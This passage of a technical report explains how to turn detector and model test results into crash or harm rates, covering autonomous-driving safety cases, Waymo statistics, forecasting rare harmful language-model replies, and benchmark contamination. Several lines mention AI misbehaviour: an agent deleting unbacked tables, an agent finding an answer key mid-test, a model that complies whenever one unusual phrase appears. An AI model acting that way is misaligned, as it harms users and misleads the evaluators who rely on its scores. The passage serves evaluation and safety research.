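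Ceccarelli and Montecchi didn't test whether their weighted score predicts collisions better than the standard one. A weighted score of 0.89 may help a developer choose a detector, but it isn't a rate, so it doesn't indicate how many crashes to expect.

### From a crash back to the missed frames

Salay and colleagues do try to calculate a rate. They start with a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and treat it as a budget to divide among what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation in which a wrong move would cause a crash with a sequence of perception errors that would cause the wrong move. Its share of the budget has to cover

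how often the situation arises × how often the errors occur in it × how often those errors end in a crash

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its detector uses lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and processes ten frames a second. A separate program tracks the stopped car and loses it only after nine missed frames in a row. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, would be enough to cause a crash in the worst case. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts at most 55.

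The relevant figure for this crash is the share of frames in which the detector misses the car directly ahead. Missing a cyclist across the street doesn't contribute to the crash, and neither does a false alarm. Salay and colleagues call this kind of measure a risk-aware performance metric. They measured this miss rate separately for crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

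| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that miss rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at the upper bound | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

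The total is about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres, which makes about 320 crashes per million miles. That is more than three times the limit of 89 in the sample claim they had criticised for not being connected to component tests. But the figure is an upper bound from a deliberately pessimistic calculation, which treats every set of 14 misses as a crash, although some would be harmless.

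Almost 90% of the total comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector's miss rate was slightly lower there. The bound for those scenes is high because the test set had only 67 suitable frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same 4.5% miss rate, the total would fall to about 1 in 88,000 approaches, or 36 crashes per million miles. Adding uncrowded frames instead, however many, would lower the total by at most about 11%. The developer could not tell from an overall recall figure which frames to collect.

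The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in frame after frame. A developer who retrains the detector, though, needs to remeasure only the miss rates, because the situations, their frequency and the number of misses it takes to cause a crash depend mainly on the car and the roads.

### Deriving the target from the safety objective

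Pai works in the opposite direction, from an acceptable failure rate to the recall a detector needs. For the aircraft sign detector, Pai starts from the rate that aviation guidance allows for minor failures. Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, to calculate that the allowed probability of missing a sign is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight has two signs, so the limit for each sign is half that, or 2 in 10,000.

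The system has time for 12 images, given the aircraft's taxiing speed, its brakes, the pilot's reaction time and the maximum detection distance of 85 metres. If it needs six detections to confirm a sign and misses are independent, it can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the limit. Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 10% to leave a margin, so the required recall is 90%.

That figure depends on the rest of the system. By the same formula, the detector could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the system needed seven. Accepting fewer detections would probably cause more false alerts. The failure counts as minor only because the pilot is also looking for signs. If the aircraft relied on the detector alone, a recall of 90% might be far too low.

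Pai also calculates that the tester needs 26,393 independent images to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the difference between 10% and 12.4%. The formula makes few assumptions, so it requires more images than other methods would. However, images from the same approach can't all count as independent.

### A complete attempt: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, with published code and data, for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The system is meant for rural roads in clear daylight, at up to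 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. Even for these conditions, the safety case needed 34 pieces of evidence.

Engineers who hadn't developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians were three figures the developers hadn't used: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
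|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The filter corrected this but also rejected real pedestrians and increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Guerin and colleagues recommend judging such a filter by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and the loss of useful function. They note that wrong rejections can themselves reduce safety.

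All of the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of the construction worker. Each figure walked through the same scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the close images. His miss rate would therefore be above 8%, over the 7% limit that SMIRK meets comfortably on the full set of images. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and SMIRK met the limits for that group. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so one mistaken rejection can matter much more than one missed image.

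The result for five-image sequences is also uncertain, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. One of these limits may be a misprint. SMIRK's rate of 2.3% passes only under the 3% limit.

Some errors in these counts are harmless. If the network draws too small a box around a distant child, the image counts as a false positive, although braking would be the right response. This is one reason Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system. They ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of conditions such as speed and distance. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Even perfect detection can't prevent such a crash, so a claim about injuries has to account for the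 car's brakes and the situations it gets into. SMIRK also passed variations of these tests and never braked for the simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that stood in for other objects.

The safety case doesn't derive its required accuracy of 93% from an acceptable rate of injuries, a weakness that the methods of Salay and Pai are meant to avoid. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an example in the guidance they followed and confirmed that it was workable for SMIRK. They adapted the limits on misses and false positives from earlier research. The tests are good evidence that SMIRK meets most of its requirements in the simulator, but much weaker evidence that a car meeting those requirements would be safe. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

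### Turning recall into belief and uncertainty

A recall figure gives no indication of how many objects it is based on or how good the test data were. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace it with three numbers that add up to 1. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that may be partly undecided. If a detector finds r objects and misses s, then

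belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In one example, a detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. If the detector had found 22 cones and missed one, the recall would be almost the same, but the uncertainty would be 0.08, about a hundred times as high.

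The formula covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of cones. Herd and colleagues add more uncertainty by judgement to allow for doubts about the data, but they don't state how much. If a reviewer set aside 10% for these doubts, the belief would fall to about 0.86. A critic could at least dispute the 10% if it were written down, whereas a recall figure alone doesn't show that there is any doubt.

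But the method treats each cone found as evidence for the claim about the detector's performance and each miss as evidence against it. Whether that makes sense depends on the claim. If the requirement is a recall of 90%, the test results make it nearly certain that the detector meets it. If the requirement is 97%, the detector almost certainly fails, because it missed 106 cones and a detector with 97% recall would be expected to miss about 73. The formula gives a belief of 0.9558 in both cases. A reviewer who wants the probability that a requirement holds should calculate it from the requirement.

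The method is more useful after release. A monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, while a violation lowers it at once. In one simulated drive, both belief and uncertainty fell, so the verdict on the detector became less favourable but more certain. Herd and colleagues chose this update rule to give prompt warnings. They acknowledge that it departs from Bayes' rule, so the resulting belief should not be treated as posterior odds.

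### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but still cause a hazard, for example when the detector can't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers must identify the risks, find the conditions that trigger them, and change the system if the risk is unacceptable. They must then show by testing that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios. They must also search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet them, until the remaining risk is small enough.

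ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements derived from the vehicle's, suitable training and test data, a documented safety argument, and monitoring after release. Neither standard specifies a recall score at which a detector is safe. Developers have to choose their own evidence and argue that it is sufficient, so a claim that a car complies is only as informative as that argument.

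### When the list of patterns is incomplete

A calculation like Salay and colleagues' covers only the patterns somebody has thought of. They include a separate allowance for the rest but leave it unspecified in their example. One basis they suggest for setting it is a US classification of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and would leave 0.6% for everything else. As they note, this assumes that crash data from human drivers also apply to automated cars. That is doubtful, because a detector can fail where a driver would not, for example by missing a stopped car because of its unusual shape.

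Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, name seven sources of uncertainty behind a detector's test accuracy, ranging from disagreement over what counts as a pedestrian to differences between the test scenes and the road. They argue that developers cannot list every relevant situation from existing knowledge and need extensive testing and field data to discover new ones. They also suggest counting how often a car in use encounters inputs unlike its training data. Developers could use that count to tell when their list of situations may be out of date, although SMIRK's filter shows that such a check can mistake a construction worker for an anomaly.

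This objection weakens a claim that a detector is safe much more than a claim that it is unsafe. If one known pattern causes more crashes than the whole budget allows, the detector fails, whatever else is missing from the list. But suppose the known patterns cause one crash per ten million kilometres and the unknown ones cause one per million. The calculation would then cover only a small part of the danger, and halving the known risk would reduce the total crash rate by less than 5%.

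Developers can partly check the list by simulating random drives and seeing whether it accounts for every crash. If it accounts for 300 independent crashes out of 300, the rule of three suggests it misses at most about 1% of the crashes the simulator can produce. The check doesn't cover situations the simulator leaves out.

### What carries over to language models

Much of this reasoning also applies to language models. A developer can start from a named harm, work out which outputs would contribute to it, and count only those. In a conversation with someone who wants to make a weapon, for example, the dangerous pattern may be several answers that are harmless separately but add up to a usable method. The developer can measure failure rates separately for different languages or conversation lengths, with an upper bound for each. As with the 67 crowded frames, this may show that most of the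 remaining risk comes from a condition that hardly anyone has tested.

The hard part for a chatbot is finding an equivalent of the 14 missed frames. Salay and colleagues could calculate that number from speeds and braking distances, but there is no comparable theory for calculating how many hints a person needs to make a weapon. Judges may also disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, while a simulator records exactly where each pedestrian stands. And a general-purpose chatbot isn't limited to a setting as simple as SMIRK's empty rural road, so its list of dangerous situations will have larger gaps.

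Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty because a user can keep rewording a request until the model answers. The frequency of dangerous situations then depends partly on the model's own weaknesses, unlike in driving, where Salay and colleagues estimate it from the spacing of intersections. ISO 21448 offers little help with this because it covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

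The method fits best when a language model has a narrow job with a limited set of actions. Suppose an agent maintains a company's database, and the harm in question is permanent loss of customer records. The developer can list the commands that delete data, check which ones the backups can reverse, and test how often the agent issues the others without permission. An agent that writes clumsy queries would still pass this test despite scoring badly on a general benchmark, while an agent that solves 99% of its tasks would fail if it deleted a table that has no backup in the remaining 1%.

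## Averages and rare severe failures

Two systems can fail equally often but do very different amounts of harm. Suppose two customer-service agents each mishandle 1,000 out of a million requests, so both have an average score of 99.9%.

| Type of failure | Cost of each | Agent A, per million requests | Agent B, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful answer | $5 | 990 | 995 |
| Wrong refund | $200 | 10 | 4 |
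| Leak of the customer database | $1 million | 0 | 1 |
| Expected total cost | | $6,950 | $1,005,775 |

Agent B costs about 145 times as much, almost entirely because of one failure. The totals come from multiplying the number of failures of each type by the cost per failure, much as Yu and colleagues did for copyright violations. Weighting by severity reveals the difference only if the data include the rare failure. In a benchmark of 10,000 requests, each agent would fail about ten times, but the leak would have only a 1% chance of appearing. Without the leak, a tester would estimate Agent B's cost for those 10,000 requests at about $58, when the true average is about $10,000.

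An average can also hide which users get the bad answers. Suppose 1% of the medical questions people ask a chatbot are about emergencies. One model fails on 1% of both ordinary and emergency questions. Another fails on 0.5% of ordinary questions and 50% of emergencies, so its average is also about 1%. In a million questions, the first model fails in 100 emergencies and the second fails in 5,000.

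Even a tiny failure rate can produce many failures under heavy use. A model that fails once per million requests and handles 100 million requests a day fails about 100 times a day. It would still pass a test of 520 requests 99.95% of the time. Deployment simulation uses far more conversations than that, but it can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues expected it to reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if the behaviour occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies. At 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 3,000 times a day.

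### Three meanings of "tail"

People often call rare failures "tail risks", after the thin end of a probability distribution. The rare part may be the input, the output or the consequence, and each case needs a different kind of test.

| What is rare | Example | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A lorry lies on its side across the road | Deliberately chosen rare inputs, and an estimate of how common they are in use |
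| The output, on an ordinary input | A model refuses a common request 99,999 times and answers it once | Many replies to the same request, or access to the model's output probabilities |
| The consequence | A chatbot misstates a dose, and for once nobody notices before the patient takes it | Evidence about what happens after the error, such as incident records |

More test data helps only if it bears on the risk in question. Collecting 10,000 replies to one request doesn't show how the model handles requests the tester never thought of. A test that collects one reply to each of 10,000 different requests could easily miss an answer the model gives once in 100,000 tries. Neither test measures how often a pharmacist would catch a wrong dose.

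### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability of succeeding in all k. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

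Suppose an erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while a consistent one always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Their average scores are the same, but over eight attempts the other two measures are very different:

| | Average score | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Consistent agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k suits tests of dangerous capability, where one success may be enough, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs a high pass^k. If the agent always fails the same tasks, the company could also identify those tasks and give them to a person, which is impossible if any task may fail at any time.

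Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measures whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes, predict their own failures and avoid harmful mistakes. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on highly structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. All the models were substantially more likely to solve a task at least once in k attempts (pass@k) than to solve it every time (pass^k). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

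The newest models broke rules considerably less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Some apparent violations were grading errors, and almost all safety scores rose once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. The evaluation uses only two benchmarks, one of general assistant questions and one of airline customer service, so progress may not be as slow in other kinds of work. Princeton University recommends stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person checks, because a 90% success rate may be enough for a coding assistant but unacceptable for an agent that manages a database.

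### How long a failure-free test has to be

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced the problem of very rare failures decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

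Developers can try to estimate a finished program's failure rate by testing it, fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the falling rate. In one experiment, removing bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to below 0.1%. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

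Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of only 16 days for the same requirement if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Because the system receives so few inputs, it can meet the requirement with a much higher failure rate per input.

At the other extreme, a popular chatbot that handles 100 million requests a day needs a failure rate below 1 in 36.5 billion to expect less than one failure a year. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 110 billion requests without a failure. That is three years of the chatbot's entire traffic, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

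Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of engineering, and that demonstrating them is more often the obstacle than meeting them. In a simple Bayesian calculation, someone who regards all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees a system run for a year without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

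### What driverless miles can settle

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take roughly ten billion miles, because a difference that small is hard to distinguish from luck.

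Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate because they are derived from Waymo's published reductions, which are mainly percentages. The 95% intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

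| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. Even for serious injuries, the difference between three crashes and 58 is far too large to be luck. The human rate is less certain than the intervals suggest, because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that about 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

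An independent study reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, read the description of each reported crash and judged whether an ordinary person would have told the police about it. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Allowing for chance variation in 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 59% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

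The overall figure again combines subgroups with very different results. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable comparison.

Deaths are still too rare to judge. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but at the national rate human drivers would average only about half a death over 50 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If Waymo's death rate is really 80% below the national rate, then after about 580 million miles it would have an 87% chance of demonstrating that its rate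 is lower. The local rate on the streets where Waymo drives may differ from the national rate, which would change these distances.

The record also combines many versions of the software. At Waymo's average rate, a new release would have about 27 injury crashes in 40 million miles, enough to notice if the rate had doubled. Human drivers would average less than half a death over that distance, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of whether the release is more or less likely to kill someone. The comparison also excludes motorways, and the results don't cover snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later checks that process against the crash record.

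### Starting from the least favourable belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything engineers knew before road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that such knowledge could help considerably if a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. But ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example of a belief they can state: "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³".

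Infinitely many priors are consistent with a statement like that. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the safety claim, so an assessor can't get a reassuring result by choosing convenient details.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n miles without a death,

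posterior odds = (0.9/0.1) × e^(0.9hn)

where h is the human death rate per mile. The odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, after 76 million miles. The distance depends heavily on how confident the assessor was at the start:

| Initial confidence in a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
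| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make testing feasible for assessors who already have fairly high confidence. Someone who begins at 50% needs slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Someone who begins at 95% needs none, so the argument then depends entirely on whether that initial confidence was justified. Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) warns that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable often turn out to be wrong, though it doesn't attribute this to dishonesty. An assessor who wants to start at 90% needs evidence from the design that answers this objection.

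The assessor also needs some prior confidence that the death rate is lower than the claim requires. Suppose she is 90% confident only that it is at or below the human rate. The least favourable prior then puts the 90% exactly at the human rate and the other 10% just above it. A record with no deaths is almost equally likely in both cases, so her confidence stays at 90% however far the car drives.

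A single death can reduce her confidence in the claim to zero, even if the car has driven a billion miles. This happens if her stated belief allows a death rate of zero, because the least favourable prior after one death puts all of the 90% on that rate, which the death rules out. Assessors avoid this by also stating a lower limit for the rate, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests they could base on the probability of a mechanical failure.

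All of this assumes that one mile without a death doesn't make a death in the next mile less likely. Salako and Zhao used the same method without that assumption and found that a long run of passes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence.

### Sampling more of what is rare

Testers can also learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on the cases most likely to matter. In the medical example, 2,000 questions drawn at random from real use would include about 20 emergencies. If the model handled all 20 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies would still be about 14%. If the test instead had 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 ordinary questions, and the model made no errors, that bound would fall to 0.3%. The bound for ordinary questions would rise from 0.15% to 0.3%, which is probably worth it.

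In stratified sampling, a tester might make emergencies half of the test questions even though they are only 1% of real use. The tester then weights the failure rates for emergencies and other questions by their shares of real use, 1% and 99%, to estimate the overall failure rate in deployment. Reweighting can't account for a dangerous kind of input that nobody has identified.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling for rare outputs. The researchers steer a model towards harmful answers so that these become common enough to count. They then correct for the steering by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

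Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 100,000 tries, and the steered model does so once in ten. A thousand answers from the original model would almost certainly include no harmful ones, while a thousand from the steered model would include about 100. Those 100 have an average weight of 1 in 10,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 1 in 100,000, which is correct. The main danger is that the steered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model does give. Most estimates would then be too low, and the sample would not reveal this.

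### Forecasting from the worst inputs

Even with better sampling, a test usually contains far fewer requests than the model will receive in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the requests that come closest to causing a failure. They measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse all 1,000 test requests and still be a thousand times as likely to answer some as others.

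Their method assumes a regular pattern among the highest of these probabilities. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᶜ

where the constants C and c depend on the model and the behaviour. The left-hand side therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. In base 10, the left-hand side has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, which means elicitation probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who had seen only refusals would have reason to expect trouble at larger scale. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

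They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. In most experiments they measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of replies. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

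Some forecasts were much further off. The average error over all settings was about a factor of 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. The direction of the errors also matters for a safety decision. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A method that usually forecasts too high can still badly mislead a developer if one of its occasional low forecasts leads to a release.

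Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of requests would have an elicitation probability above a given threshold, such as 50%, when few or no requests in the test did. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000. In a smaller experiment, they generated real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the worst request was only a factor of about 1.5. But the forecasts covered at most 10,000 requests, and a keyword doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

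Most of the risk can come from many requests that are each unlikely to get a harmful answer, rather than from the single worst request. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from tests of 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

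All these forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. In the experiments they did, because a language model wrote all the requests for each substance from the same instructions. But real attackers change their methods when one fails. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, while a forecast from 1,000 test requests to 100 million requests a day extrapolates by a factor of 100,000.

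The pattern can also break if the worst failures have a different cause from the ones in the test. Suppose a model consistently refuses ordinary harmful requests but always complies when a request contains one unusual phrase. A test without that phrase would show low elicitation probabilities that rise slowly with scale, so the forecast would be falsely reassuring. Testers could search for such a phrase by optimising prompts, but Jones and colleagues note that these searches can miss real failures and find ones too rare to occur in practice. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, on real users' requests. A developer could then update the forecast as use grows and intervene before the first harmful answer.

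## Contamination and tuning to the test

The calculations so far treat the test as new to the model and the published score as the only one the developer obtained. Both assumptions can easily be false. Many benchmarks are public, and a developer may test dozens of versions of a model before releasing one. A score can then rise without a matching gain in safety, in four main ways:

| How the score rises | Example | Effect on the evidence |
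|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | The model trained on the 520 harmful requests, with a refusal after each | Memorised items provide no evidence |
| Training on close variants | The model trained on thousands of other requests in the same blunt style | A good score says little about requests in other styles |
| Choosing among versions | The developer tests twenty versions and publishes the best score | A good score becomes more likely at every failure rate |
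| Finding answers during the test | An agent finds a published answer key on the web | The affected items provide no evidence, but logs may identify them |

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test items or their answers, before or during the test, and its score therefore overstates its performance on new items. Suppose a model has memorised refusals to half of the 520 requests. A run with no failures is then evidence only about the other 260, and it multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100 by 3.7 instead of 13.7. If the model has memorised nine tenths of the requests, the factor is 1.3. A reviewer rarely knows how many requests the model has memorised, so she has to include the possibility of contamination in her test doubt.

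The effect of training on close variants is harder to quantify, because the score may still be accurate for the kind of request in the test. The likelihood ratio falls only for claims that extend beyond such requests, as in the earlier example of developers who trained their models to pass a refusal test.

### Publishing the best of twenty

Suppose a developer has twenty equally safe versions of a model, each of which fails on 2% of harmful requests. It tests every version on 500 requests and publishes the best result. Each version fails ten times on average, with a standard deviation of about three. The average for the best of m versions is

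P(X > 0)ᵐ + P(X > 1)ᵐ + P(X > 2)ᵐ + …

where X is the number of failures by a single version. For twenty versions, this comes to 4.7 failures. The developer therefore publishes a score of about 99.1% when the true rate is 98%. That looks like a small exaggeration, but it cuts the apparent failure rate by more than half.

| Versions tested | Average failures of the best version | Published failure rate |
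|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.6% |

A reader who doesn't know that the reported version was the best of twenty can draw the wrong conclusion. Five failures in 500 requests from a single version would favour a failure rate of 1% over 2% by a factor of 4.8. But if all twenty versions failed on 1% of requests, the best of them would fail only 1.4 times on average, so five failures by the best of twenty is strong evidence for 2% over 1%. Selection also weakens the evidence from a clean run. If only one version was tested, 520 requests without a failure favour a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of 13.7. That factor falls to 7.7 if the clean run is the best of twenty, and to 2.4 if it is the best of 100.

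These figures assume that the versions fail independently. Versions of one model often fail on the same requests, which makes their scores more alike and the exaggeration smaller. Versions also differ in safety, so the one with the best score is usually somewhat safer than average. If the real differences are about as large as the chance variation, roughly half of its lead over the average score is real. The developer can estimate how much is real by testing the chosen version again on 500 new requests, and can publish that result instead of the original score.

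*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

To test the effect of a second attempt, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that could keep the higher score would gain four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

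Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study shows that Meta could have gained from testing them, but not how much it did. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. It acknowledges that some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

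Selecting the highest score can also make a safety assessment more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports many dangerous-capability results from whichever snapshot of the model scored highest during training. These results probably overstate what the released model can do, which is the safer error when arguing that the model lacks an ability.

### How much exposure has raised scores

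The cleanest way to measure contamination is to write a new test just like the old one and compare the scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

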